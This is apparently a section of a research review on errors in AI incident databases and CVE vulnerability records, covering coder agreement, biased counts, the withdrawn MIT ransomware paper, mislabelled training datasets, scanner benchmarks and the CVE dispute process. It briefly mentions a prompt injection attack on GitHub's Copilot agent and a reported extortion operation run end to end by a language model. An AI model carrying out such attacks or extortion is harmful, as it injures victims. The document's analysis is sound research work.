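Paeth and colleagues are therefore right that some uncertainty will remain, but that is no reason for an editor to stop looking. AIID's record of the Texas crash needed only an update from a public report. Two versions of "unknown" would help, one for facts that somebody could still disclose or investigate and one for facts that can no longer be recovered.

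### What agreement between coders measures

Studies of incident records often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of records on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 incidents involved a physical injury. Both answer yes for 10 incidents and no for 80, and they disagree on the other 10, each answering yes to five. They agree on 90 per cent. But each coder answered yes 15 per cent of the time, and random answers at those rates would agree on 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5 per cent. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), which is 0.61. If both had answered yes for 45 incidents and no for 45, and split the other 10 the same way, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.80. So 90 per cent agreement is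 less impressive when one answer is much more common than the other.

Allmendinger and colleagues used the model Claude Opus 5.5 to label all 9,001 incidents in their merged collection. On 100 of them, its agreement with a human coder reached a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labelled a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, agreement between the models varied by label:

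| Label | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Provider of the AI system | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Type of risk | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Where the harm arose (the system, its use or wider society) | 0.73 to 0.80 |
| Deployer of the AI system | 0.66 to 0.84 |

By a common convention, all these figures are "substantial" or better. The deployer label had the lowest value and the widest range, which is unsurprising because an attacker can easily be recorded as the deployer. The 0.92 figure combines several labels, so agreement with the human on the deployer label alone could be lower.

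None of these figures measures whether the labels are true. The coding rules required coders to use only the record and its articles, and to count harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported harm. Two careful coders given only the April 2021 articles about the Texas crash would both conclude that nobody was driving, and could support that conclusion with the same quotation. If 10 of 100 records rested on articles that named the wrong company, and both coders read every article perfectly, kappa would be 1 even though 10 per cent of the company labels would be wrong.

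The two models also come from the same developer, Anthropic, so they may misread the same passages. To measure accuracy, a researcher would have to take a sample of incidents with a later court judgment or official investigation, hide that document from the coders and compare their labels with its findings. The sample would not be typical, since serious transport accidents are more likely than most incidents to be investigated, but it would allow a check on accuracy, which kappa does not measure.

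### Finding records of harm to workers

A correct record is of little use if researchers cannot find it. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tried to collect the incidents in AIM and AIID that affected workers.

AIM's "workers" filter returned 600 US incidents from January 2023 to August 2024, with 6,744 news reports. AIM had marked 35 per cent of them (about 210) as future threats, meaning the harm had not happened, compared with 25 per cent of the whole database. The tag also did not separate people whose jobs AI was changing from engineers under pressure to build AI systems. Arts and entertainment was heavily represented, probably in part because the press covered the Hollywood strikes closely.

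AIID had no such filter. Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents, searched their reports for seven terms and judged by hand whether each result concerned workplace harm that AI had already caused or contributed to.

| Search term | Incidents found | Labour-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Workplace | 37 | 22 | 59% |
| Firing | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| Unemployment | 8 | 4 | 50% |
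| Hiring | 44 | 21 | 48% |
| Worker death | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| Compensation | 33 | 11 | 33% |
| All terms, without repeats | 127 | 57 | 45% |

(The paper's text gives 126 incidents instead of 127.) More than half of the results were irrelevant. The search term "compensation", for example, also found settlements with consumers. Every incident found by "scheduling" was relevant, but the term found only six of the 57 relevant incidents. The search did not return the other 594 incidents in the database, so 57 is a minimum and nobody knows how many labour harms it missed.

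The choice of article also affects what a researcher learns about the cause. Reports on Amazon's recruiting tool, which marked down female applicants, used the same evidence, but some blamed sexist training data while others wrongly presented this kind of software as better than human judgment. Labour was often just a background theme, so only one of the reports attached to an incident might identify it as a workplace harm.

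Ledford's data are from August 2024, and AIID's records now have risk labels from the MIT tracker, including one for inequality and declining job quality. That label would still miss many harms to workers. Allmendinger and colleagues, who use the same categories, put the bear-repellent accident under lack of robustness, and their rules would put a biased hiring tool under discrimination. Anyone studying harm to workers has to search several categories and then read the records to see who was hurt.

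## Measuring what record errors do to research results

In a study of thousands of records, errors matter when they are common enough, or vary enough from year to year, to change the reported number. A researcher can often estimate the size of that change from a hand-checked sample, without cleaning the whole dataset.

### A count that rises when nothing has changed

A simple model splits a yearly count into three parts:

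recorded count = *N* × (1 + *d*) + *F*

*N* is the number of real incidents with at least one record, *d* is the average number of extra records per incident, and *F* is the number of false records. Suppose the databases record 500 real incidents in each of two years, but in the second year editors merge duplicates less carefully and let in more false reports.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
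| Real incidents (*N*) | 500 | 500 |
| Extra records per incident (*d*) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Duplicates (*N* × *d*) | 25 | 100 |
| False records (*F*) | 10 | 60 |
| Recorded count | 535 | 660 |

The count rises by 23 per cent although nothing outside the database has changed. Of the 125 additional records, 75 are duplicates and 50 are false.

A large enough random sample can reveal the false records. Their share rises from 1.9 to 9.1 per cent, so a researcher who checks 100 records from each year might find two and then nine. The 95 per cent intervals for those results overlap (0.6 to 7.0 per cent and 4.8 to 16.2 per cent). With 400 records from each year, the researcher would typically find eight and then 36, and the intervals would not overlap.

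Duplicates need a different check, because a sample of single records will rarely include two records of the same event. For each real record in the sample, the researcher has to search the whole dataset for others about that event. If the event has *k* records in all, each one counts as 1/*k* of an incident. False records count as zero. Multiplying the average of these weights by the size of the dataset gives an estimate of *N*.

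Errors distort a trend less when they stay the same from year to year. If *d* were 0.20 and *F* were 60 in both years, and real incidents rose from 500 to 600, the count would rise from 660 to 780. That is an increase of 18 per cent instead of 20, even though the count would be at least 30 per cent too high in both years.

### Searching for a rare category

Even an accurate filter can produce a poor dataset when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 vulnerability records concern AI, and a filter catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly admitting 1 per cent of the rest:

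- It keeps 900 of the 1,000 AI records.
- It also keeps 990 of the 99,000 other records.
- Of the 1,890 records it returns, only 48 per cent concern AI.

Reducing the rate of wrong admissions to 0.1 per cent would leave 99 unrelated records in the set, and 90 per cent of the set would be AI records. Catching every AI record would barely help, since AI records would still make up only about half of the set (1,000 of 1,990).

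The unrelated records also cause the total to understate growth. If AI's share doubles to 2 per cent, the filter returns 1,800 AI records and 980 others. The total rises by 47 per cent even though the real number has doubled.

Checking a sample of the records the filter kept will quickly expose the unrelated ones. Finding the records it missed is much harder, because the 100 missed records are scattered among 98,110 rejected ones. A random sample of 400 rejected records would contain none of them about two times in three. A better test is to collect AI records from another source, such as a vendor's own advisories, and count how many the filter finds.

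### Estimating unseen incidents from overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Researchers can use the same arithmetic to estimate the total number of incidents from two databases. If one holds *a* incidents, the other *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. The method assumes that each incident is equally likely to enter a database, that entering one makes it no more likely to enter the other, and that the researcher recognises every match.

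Suppose there are really 1,000 incidents, of which one database has 400 and the other 300:

| Situation | Matches found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The databases are independent and the researcher finds every match | 120 | 1,000 |
| The researcher misses a quarter of the matches | 90 | 1,333 |
| Both databases rely on the same newspapers, so 200 incidents overlap | 200 | 600 |
| Both rely on the same newspapers and the researcher misses 40 per cent of the matches | 120 | 1,000 |

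The last estimate is right only because two large errors happen to cancel, and a researcher could not distinguish it from the first using the data. AIID and AIM both depend on the press, so their overlap is probably larger than chance would produce. No formula based on that overlap can count the incidents the press never covered.

Missed matches are also common in vulnerability data. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 470,921 reports that aim to demonstrate a flaw, and only 18.5 per cent carried a CVE number. Some finders publish before a number exists and never add it. One report appeared on CXSecurity in February 2022, three months before its CVE record. Another had a weakness code where the CVE number belonged.

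This affects the study's best-known result, that 78.9 per cent of CVE records have no available demonstration. Dang and colleagues matched reports to records by CVE number, so they counted demonstrations without a number as missing, and they list omitted numbers among the causes of the result. The size of the error is hard to estimate because more than half of the reports came from two general bug trackers, and many may describe ordinary bugs. If 5 per cent of the unnumbered reports each belonged to a different record apparently without a demonstration, the share without one would fall to about 71 per cent.

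### Reporting, deployment and harm

Even with every duplicate and false record removed, a database's count covers only what people reported. Mengesha and colleagues argue that any raw count of AI incidents combines the effects of how readily people report them, how widely people use AI, and how often each use causes harm.

Suppose people use a system a million times in a year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and the press reports a tenth of the cases. That gives 100 harms and 10 records. The next year people use it three million times, one use in 20,000 causes harm, and the press reports a fifth. Now there are 150 harms and 30 records. The number of records has tripled, while total harm has risen by half and the risk of harm per use has halved.

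The researchers still use the data but draw more limited conclusions from it. They estimate harm and use separately for two periods and compare the changes, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. If the press had reported a tenth of the cases in both years, the records would have risen by half, from 10 to 15, just as the true harm did. They then classify the result by whether use and harm per use are growing. The example would be "mitigating" because use grew while harm per use fell. If both had grown, it would be "escalating". They give no estimate for a quantity whose plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

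They also show how to carry uncertainty through the calculation. Each of the four estimates (harm and use in each period) has an uncertainty factor *u*, and 95 per cent of the time the true value should lie between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate multiplied by *u*. If *u* is 1.5 for all four and estimated harm per use rose by 50 per cent, there is still about a one in six chance that actual harm per use fell.

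This defence of trends is sound if the bias is stable, which a researcher has to show. The bias can change when a widely reported lawsuit makes journalists look for similar cases, or when a database changes its method, as AIM did in November 2024. The 23 per cent rise in the first example came entirely from a change in bias.

Recorded counts can still serve as lower bounds on harm, but only after a researcher removes duplicates, false records, and composites. In the first example, 660 records described only 500 incidents.

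OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's news into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage instead of its raw count. Shares do not change when coverage of every theme grows at the same rate. But a falling share is no evidence that a risk has declined, because a theme that goes from 100 of 1,000 articles to 150 of 2,000 loses share while its coverage grows by half.

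### A yearly count that later changed

Stanford University's AI Index publishes the most quoted annual figures, which it takes from AIID. Its 2024 edition reported 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition reported 233 for 2024, a rise of 56.4 per cent, which implies about 149 for 2023. The count for 2023 therefore grew by around 21 per cent after the 2024 edition came out.

Some of that growth is expected, because volunteers submit old cases and editors add them under the date the event happened. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts the AI Index figures, warns that AIID keeps updating its numbers, including those for past years. A copy of the page archived in March 2026 still used data from April 2025, so anyone quoting the chart then was using figures nearly a year old.

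The revision affects the growth rate as well as the level. The 56.4 per cent figure probably understates the growth in recorded incidents, because it compares a new count for 2024 with a count for 2023 that had an extra year to accumulate submissions. The counts first published in each edition, 123 and 233, give a rise of 89 per cent, which is the fairer comparison if submissions arrived at the same speed in both years.

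### The withdrawn ransomware paper

The working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) reported that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays. It came from the research group Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, and two of its four authors worked for the security company Safe Security.

The paper claimed that "AI-enabled Threat Actors" carried out 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83 per cent. It lists eight such groups, led by LockBit with 815 attacks and RansomHub with 548, and the eight totals add up to exactly 2,272. So Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by a group that they believed used AI for something, whether or not AI played any part in that attack. If those groups had used AI in a tenth of their attacks, those AI-assisted attacks would have made up about 8 per cent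 of all recorded attacks.

The denominator also has a problem. The paper gives 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware events, but this is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks in a later table of the "top 10 AI associated" groups, which are the same eight plus Play and Medusa. The total therefore appears to leave out every other group, which would make 80.83 per cent the eight groups' share of attacks by those ten. The table's heading describes all ten as associated with AI, and counting them all would have made the figure 100 per cent.

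The paper dates the 2,811 attacks to 2024 in one place and to 2023 and 2024 in another. The table also shows that the total must be for 2024, because the eight groups alone had 4,534 attacks over the two years.

Security specialists criticized the paper on other grounds. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont called its findings "almost complete nonsense". The paper described nearly every major group as using AI, but Beaumont, who monitors many of these groups, said that this was false and that the paper gave no evidence for it. The paper also used Emotet as an example, although Beaumont said that this malware had been gone for years. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that specialists could not tell how the researchers had established that AI was involved.

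MIT Sloan removed the paper later in 2025 and said it was being updated after recent reviews. It also edited its own article on the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, to remove references to the paper. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. This is a retreat from the original claim, because it implies that the paper had not measured how much ransomware uses AI.

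By then the number had spread. MIT CAMS's summary of the group's own conference records a speaker saying that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic rested on "comprehensive, real-world data". TechRadar ran the claim under the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, months before it reported the withdrawal. Each retelling left out the inference from "attacks by groups that use AI" to "attacks powered by AI", which most needed checking.

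The withdrawal does not mean that criminals rarely use AI. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described what it believed was the first documented extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish (Alger, 2026, *Researchers Discover First Documented Case of Agentic Ransomware*). If Sysdig is right, the withdrawn paper's claim that AI was already "automating entire attack sequences" came more than a year before anyone documented a complete case.

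### Mislabelled code in training sets and benchmarks

Researchers train programs to find vulnerable code on functions, which are named blocks of code, labelled as vulnerable or safe. Most labels come from public records. As *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a common method is to find the commit that fixed a recorded flaw, then label the code before the fix as vulnerable and the code after it as secure.

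A fix often changes code that was never at fault. One commit in the compression library zstd fixed CVE-2019-11922 and changed four functions, all of which the dataset BigVul labels as vulnerable. Only one lacked a required check on the size of a buffer, and the changes to the other three just added logging. The record also mislabels the weakness as a race between two operations.

*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used this case to illustrate an audit of all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three widely used datasets. For each function, an AI agent (Claude Opus 5.0) rebuilt the old software, tried to trigger the flaw and ran the same attack on the fixed version. The agent could reject a label only if the attack had reached the disputed code, a suitable tool was monitoring for the fault, and the source code showed why the fault did not occur. If the only evidence was a failed attack,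 the label remained undecided.

| Dataset | Functions labelled vulnerable | Confirmed | Label rejected | Undecided | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 10,900 | 40.5% | 43.4% | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 55.7% | 10.6% | 32.3% | 1.3% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 92.2% | 1.4% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| All | 35,849 | 57.2% | 19.0% | 22.3% | 1.5% |

PrimeVul does so much better largely because of how its creators labeled functions. They label a function as vulnerable if it is the only one the fix changed or if the CVE description points to it. BigVul has nearly twice as many functions, but fewer confirmed ones.

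Two of the study's authors judged 581 cases without seeing the agent's decisions, and they supported at least 90 per cent of those decisions in every group. A comparison with two earlier manual audits of BigVul from outside the study also gives some reassurance. The agent agreed with one audit about as well as the audits agreed with each other (kappa 0.55 in both cases), but less well with the other (0.36).

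However, "confirmed" means only that the function contains some security defect, which may not be the one in the CVE record. In 17 of the 21 disagreements with the first manual audit, the agent confirmed a function that the human auditors called secure, often because they traced the recorded flaw to a different function. A study that links code to particular CVE records would need a stricter test and would find more errors.

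### What wrong labels do to the scores

Zhang and Chen also measured how the errors affect five detection programs. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a program finds most of the vulnerable functions and raises few false alarms. When they rescored the unchanged programs with the corrected labels, F1 fell for all five on both BigVul and DiverseVul.

On BigVul, the detector LineVul's score fell from 0.86 to 0.59 after the correction, and the share of its alarms that counted as right fell from 91 to 47 per cent. When the researchers left out the functions that the audit had cleared, instead of counting them as safe, the score was 0.79. Most of the drop therefore came from LineVul flagging those functions. It had probably learned, in part, to recognise code that tends to change in a security fix.

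Wrong labels can also change which tool ranks first. On BigVul's original labels, CodeT5 came first with 0.88 and DeepDFA third with 0.68. On the corrected labels, DeepDFA led with 0.63 and CodeT5 scored 0.61. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers reset DeepDFA's threshold for flagging code as vulnerable but left CodeT5's alone, and the two programs could not process exactly the same functions.

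Retraining on corrected labels raised F1 for four of the five programs on each dataset. On BigVul, though, most of that gain disappeared when the test left out the rejected functions. Each result also comes from a single training run. The evidence that bad labels inflate scores is stronger than the evidence that better labels produce better detectors. Earlier work also suggests that better labels help. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) cites an experiment in which making 30 per cent of the labels wrong cut F1 by more than 20 per cent.

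That paper also misreports a 2023 audit by Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, stating that between 20 and 71 per cent of labels in real-world datasets were accurate. The audit gives that range as the share that was inaccurate, and Zhang and Chen cite it correctly. The reversal makes the best dataset appear to have 29 per cent of its labels wrong instead of 20.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading when one category is rare. In the benchmark that Zhang and Chen built from all three corrected datasets, only 3 per cent of functions are vulnerable. CodeT5, the best detector on it, classified 96 per cent of functions correctly, but labelling every function safe would have been correct for 97 per cent. CodeT5 found only 40 per cent of the vulnerable functions, and fewer than half of the functions it flagged were vulnerable.

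Many errors will remain even with better collection methods. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that for about one in six CVE records in one benchmark, nobody could reliably recover the intended label from the code provided, because the flaw depends on code elsewhere. Generating artificial examples doesn't solve the problem. One generator produced 686,000 samples, but only 69 per cent were correct, so more than 200,000 were probably wrong.

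New datasets also continue to inherit unchecked fields. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) presents 503,332 functions and identifies the flawed lines with unusual care, but its approach to weakness types is "blindly trusting the NVD for now". A program trained on this dataset to name weaknesses will be rewarded for repeating the NVD's mistakes, such as labelling consequences as causes, an error found in the CWE audit.

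### Scanners graded against a database

Tests of scanners have a similar problem, because the answer key often comes from one of the databases that scanners use. Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, tested five tools and advisory services on 1,000 OSV entries, 250 from each of four package systems. Each entry paired a flaw with one release of a package. The researchers point out that OSV would score perfectly on this test because its own entries are the answer key.

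They report recall, the share of OSV's entries that a tool found, and overlap, the share of a tool's findings that OSV also had.

| Tool | Recall | Overlap, as published | Overlap, all findings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Dependency-Track | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Snyk | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| OSS Index | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

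The test favors the two leaders because both share data with OSV. Trivy uses OSV as one of its sources, and OSV republishes GitHub's advisories. OSS Index, which maintains its own database, had the lowest recall. It may miss more flaws, or it may disagree with OSV more often, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. If OSV wrongly lists a release as affected, the test counts that error as a correct detection for scanners that copy it and as a miss for scanners that don't.

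Findings outside OSV are just as ambiguous. GitHub's database returned 931 such findings, and Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that some may be real flaws OSV had not yet listed. They call these findings false positives only "relative to" the answer key. A low overlap can therefore mean that a tool raises false alarms or that it reports real flaws missing from OSV.

The published overlap is also an average that weights the four package systems equally, regardless of how many findings each produced. OSS Index ranks first on this average but third, behind Trivy and Dependency-Track, when all findings are pooled. It drops because its 0.99 overlap for JavaScript packages comes from only 80 findings, while its 0.53 for Python packages comes from 367.

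Duplicates also entered the statistics. The researchers ran every tool twice, got identical results and included both runs in their significance tests, so each entry counted twice. Trivy found 13 more entries than GitHub's database, but the test used a difference of 26. Correcting this would not change which differences count as significant. However, the entries overlap in other ways. The 1,000 rows cover only 189 CVE numbers, and one JavaScript package accounts for 200 rows, so the sample is effectively much smaller than it looks.

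A fairer test would pick package releases at random and have people check the code to see which flaws affect them, including findings that only one scanner reports. Chen and colleagues needed about half an hour per flaw to trace affected versions. At that rate, checking the 189 CVE numbers would take about 95 hours.

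## Getting records corrected and keeping errors out

Usually only the organisation that wrote a record can correct it. Because several organisations can add data to one CVE record, the first step is to find out who supplied the wrong part.

| What is wrong | Where to send the correction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The CVE record itself | The CNA named in it | The CNA, then the Roots above it |
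| Data that NVD or CISA added | NIST or CISA | The organisation that added it |
| A vendor's or project's own advisory | The vendor or project | The vendor or project |
| An entry in GitHub's Advisory Database | GitHub, as a suggested edit | GitHub's staff |
| An AIID record | AIID's submission form | AIID's editors |
| An AIAAIC entry | AIAAIC | AIAAIC's editors |
| An AIM entry | The OECD | The OECD |

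Since corrections often fail to reach other sites, the requester should also write to any that still show the old version.

### Disputing a CVE record

A request to a CNA should give the CVE number, the change wanted and the evidence for it, according to Plushcap's *How to request a change to a CVE record*, a summary of GitHub's guide. Most CNAs prefer email, but MITRE uses a web form. Naming the remedy helps, because a CNA can correct a field, add the "disputed" tag, merge duplicates, split one record into several or reject the record. The CVE Program's August 2026 rules recommend, but do not require, that CNAs correct materially wrong information.

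The CVE Program (2022) set these stages in the first version of its dispute policy:

1. The CNA acknowledges the dispute within three business days.
2. It decides within another five, or tells the parties that it needs more time.
3. If the extension exceeds 15 business days, or the disputing party rejects the outcome, the case can go to the CNA's Root and then to the top-level Root. Each follows the same procedure.
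4. The Council of Roots may then take the case, and its decision is final.

A second version of the procedure took effect on 2 July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*. The CVE Program (2025) said it had streamlined the procedure because many people found the old one complex and opaque. Requesters should therefore check the current deadlines before relying on these.

Winning a dispute does not guarantee a corrected record. Under the 2022 policy, if the CNA still refused to correct the record, a CNA of last resort would only add the "disputed" tag and the reasons. The CVE Board acknowledges in its minutes that permanently disputed records remain a problem.

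The time a case takes varies widely. Under public pressure, MITRE withdrew the fabricated SQLite records four days after publishing the first of them. A quieter dispute about curl, a program for transferring data, took MITRE at least 134 days.

Few disputes end in withdrawal. On 7 January 2026 runZero counted 40,480 records with 2025 numbers. CNAs had rejected 1,648 of them, including 1,545 that were never published. runZero lists 85 as withdrawn after publication and 18 as withdrawn after a dispute. Its total adds up only if these two groups don't overlap, which makes 103 withdrawals, or about one in 380 published records. CNAs withdrew at least two more 2025 records, both about Open WebUI, in June 2026.

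One explanation runZero offers is that few people dispute records because it is so much trouble. A report covered by SecurityBrief supports this, finding that maintainers often fix the reported bug instead of going through a complex procedure. A fixing commit therefore shows that the maintainer changed the code, but not necessarily that they agreed the bug was a vulnerability.

### Correcting an incident record

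The most useful document to send AIID is one that changes the account of an incident, such as a court judgment or an investigator's findings. Editors can attach it to the existing record as a new report and revise the title and labels. This can take years, as with the outdated title of the Texas Tesla crash record, although perhaps nobody had sent the editors the investigators' findings.

AIAAIC also accepts submissions from the public. AIM is harder to correct because its published procedure has no step for corrections from readers. Anyone who finds a wrong entry has to write to the OECD, and should cite the original articles instead until the entry is corrected.

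### Becoming a CNA

A maintainer who is tired of disputing other people's records can apply to become a CNA. The curl project did so and has since published 57 vulnerabilities under its own CVE numbers. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) calls the role "low maintenance", since getting a number takes one automated request. But curl already had a working procedure for handling vulnerability reports, and a project without one would have to create it.

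A CNA needs its Root's approval for the range of products it covers. It must publish its disclosure policy, answer requests promptly and publish each record within 72 hours of making its number public. A vendor CNA must also keep a page of advisories that anyone can read without logging in.

After the fabricated SQLite records, a forum participant sent Hipp a guide to becoming a CNA. Hipp replied, "Yikes, that's a lot of process." Another participant, who had worked near a CNA team, said certification was "a chore and a half" but the upkeep was fairly light.

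If SQLite had been a CNA, MITRE would have had to consult SQLite's developers before publishing, which would probably have stopped the batch. But Hipp would still have had to answer dozens of claims, with three days to do so because they were already public, and a Root would still have ruled on any that SQLite declined.

A vendor can also request CVE numbers from MITRE without becoming a CNA, and MITRE prefers this to a request from the finder. The CVE Program may ask for verification of the vendor's internet domain. This makes genuine reports easier to trust but does not stop a stranger from filing a false one.

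### When a vendor controls records of its own flaws

The curl dispute was about a vendor's decision not to create a record. Because of a bug, curl could accept a security certificate that did not cover a website's name if the name began with a stray dot. The internet's naming system does not allow such names, so an attacker would usually need local access to exploit the bug.

The curl project fixed the bug in December 2025 but considered the risk too small for a CVE number. The finder appealed to MITRE, which contacted curl in February 2026. MITRE asked for the project's reasons again in May and June, received much the same answer each time, and agreed with curl on 24 June.

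The decision is defensible, and anyone can check it because the code and the discussion are public. Stenberg's argument about workload calls for more caution. The curl library has around 30 billion installations, so every CVE record creates work for security teams around the world. That is a good reason to avoid trivial records, but the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has no minimum level of risk. Another CNA might have assigned the same bug a CVE number. Differences between two vendors' vulnerability counts therefore partly reflect their different thresholds for issuing CVE records.

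AI developers now have the same power. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) gives the scope as software, services and open-source projects that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes. A report like the one behind CVE-2026-35021, the withdrawn Claude Code record, would now go first to Anthropic, which knows its own code and might have seen at once that normal use could not trigger the problem.

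But a vendor can also keep quiet about a real flaw. GitHub was already a CNA when it paid a bounty for the prompt injection attack on its Copilot agent, but it assigned no CVE number. The conflict of interest seems to affect whether vendors create a record more than how severe they rate the flaw. In the data that Zhang, Massacci and Zhang collected, vendors tended to give higher severity scores than NVD when the two differed.

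The August 2026 rules give finders some protection. A CNA may not refuse to assign a number solely because the technology is AI. It also loses its right of first refusal if its only method for requesting a number comes with terms that restrict the work needed to assign and publish one. A finder can appeal to the Root, and Red Hat, which acts as a Root, lists slow replies and refusals to assign among the grounds for complaint. In one case in the CVE Board's minutes, a second CNA challenged a vendor on a researcher's behalf and published the record itself.

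All these protections depend on someone outside the vendor finding the flaw and being willing to pursue it. If a vendor discovers a flaw in its own hosted AI service, the rules recommend disclosure when the flaw could cause significant harm, but nobody outside may ever know the flaw existed. CISA has argued against handing the CVE Program to private organisations because they face conflicts of interest, but the programme already accepts such a conflict when it lets vendors assign CVE IDs to their own flaws.

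### Checking claims before publication

The SQLite case is a good argument for validating reports before publication, since comparing a line number with the length of a file takes seconds. A team at the University of California, Irvine, is developing a tool called MINT for this kind of check. According to the CVE Program's notes on its July 2026 forum, MINT looks for the files and functions that a report mentions, assesses the report against the project's own security policy and writes a summary for a person to verify.

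Checking whether the cited code exists would have caught three of the six records that Berger tested. The other three cited code that exists but does not behave as described. Catching the first three would still have been enough to prompt a closer look at everything else from the same account.

The check may become less effective. Participants at the forum reported that obviously bad submissions are disappearing and that false reports now often look professional. The check also needs source code, which the CNA may not have for a commercial product.

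Reproducing every attack would catch more errors, but it would delay warnings about real flaws, and CNAs of last resort rely on overloaded suppliers for product knowledge. Several speakers wanted finders to supply a demonstration, tests and, where possible, a patch. This would help maintainers with honest reports, but it would not have stopped the SQLite batch, because those advisories included demonstrations that nobody ran before publication.

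### Required fields and better data structures

CNAs at an October 2025 workshop asked for clearer requirements on what a record must contain (CVE Program, *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries*, 2025). Required fields leave fewer gaps, which makes records easier to search and count, but they can encourage filler. A participant in Hipp's forum thread pointed out that MITRE often enters "n/a" as the affected product because the format requires an entry.

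The August rule that lets a CNA add the type of flaw later is an improvement for research, because researchers can exclude records where the type is "unknown" but may not notice when a CNA has guessed.

A field can be filled in and still be wrong. In November 2026 MITRE acknowledged that 87 per cent of its recent CVE records had inaccurate publication times, and it plans to retire the old system that caused the errors in 2027 (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). Anyone studying how quickly flaws become public should compare those times with the version history of the CVE Program's public repository.

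Art Manion, the CVE Board member who intervened in the dnsmasq dispute, thinks such problems start with the design of the databases. In Help Net Security's *Fixing vulnerability data quality requires fixing the architecture first*, Manion proposes treating a record as a set of separate statements that each have a source and that others can verify or refute. Manion's group also looked for a minimum set of facts that would confirm that records in two databases describe the same flaw, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

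This design would help most with withdrawals. If every copied severity score pointed to the claim it was based on, software could remove the score when the claim was withdrawn. The design would do less to keep false claims out, since the SQLite advisories entered databases even though their origin was visible from the start. Manion also admits that nobody can guarantee adoption, and the group is still working out principles rather than writing a specification.

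### AI-assisted enrichment with human review

*Improving CVE*, by the non-profit CVE Foundation, proposes adding a language model to Vulnogram, a tool for writing CVE records. The model would suggest severity scores, weakness types and affected products, and experts would correct its suggestions. The foundation says about 20 per cent of active CNAs started adding scores and weakness types after the CVE Program encouraged them to in 2024. The programme had no built-in way to check the accuracy of these additions.

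In 2025, Jericho opposed using AI for this work, citing services that invented CVE numbers. Software can now prevent that error by looking up every number before publication, but wrong judgments are harder to catch. One speaker at the July forum reported that models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the exact weakness type. Another speaker found that models score severity better when they assess each part of the CVSS formula separately than when they produce the overall score directly.

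The CWE audit by Nong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much human review helps. Automatically replacing every label the first model disagreed with would have introduced about four errors for each one it removed. Using the two models to select records for human review worked much better, since about three-quarters of the labels the models rejected were wrong. Language models are therefore more useful here for finding doubtful labels than for choosing the correct ones.

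### Replacing the CVE system or leaving it alone

Jericho also wrote that CVE "can't be saved in its current state". In *VDB Woes*, Jericho (2026) explains why running any vulnerability database is hard. Staff have to judge everything from a one-line demonstration to a 40-page cryptography paper and recognize entirely false reports, day after day, and people with those skills rarely want the job.

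Jericho, who has worked on competing commercial databases, believes the public databases waste their money. A freedom of information request showed that NVD's budget rose from about $1 million in 2015 to $6.1 million in 2019. Jericho says NVD and MITRE each receive five to ten times as much as most commercial databases and deliver a fraction of the value, but gives no commercial budgets.

The history in the same essay weakens the case for starting a new catalogue. SecurityFocus and OSVDB both closed their public databases, and OSVDB had relied on a handful of volunteers for a decade. Jericho thinks error-prone advisories cause more mistakes than database staff do, and a new catalogue would have to use the same advisories.

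The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* focuses on governance and proposes a successor catalogue with more open decision-making and funding from several countries, since the US government has been the CVE Program's only funder. Shared funding would reduce the risk that one government's budget decision halts the work, but it would not by itself pay anyone to read the advisories.

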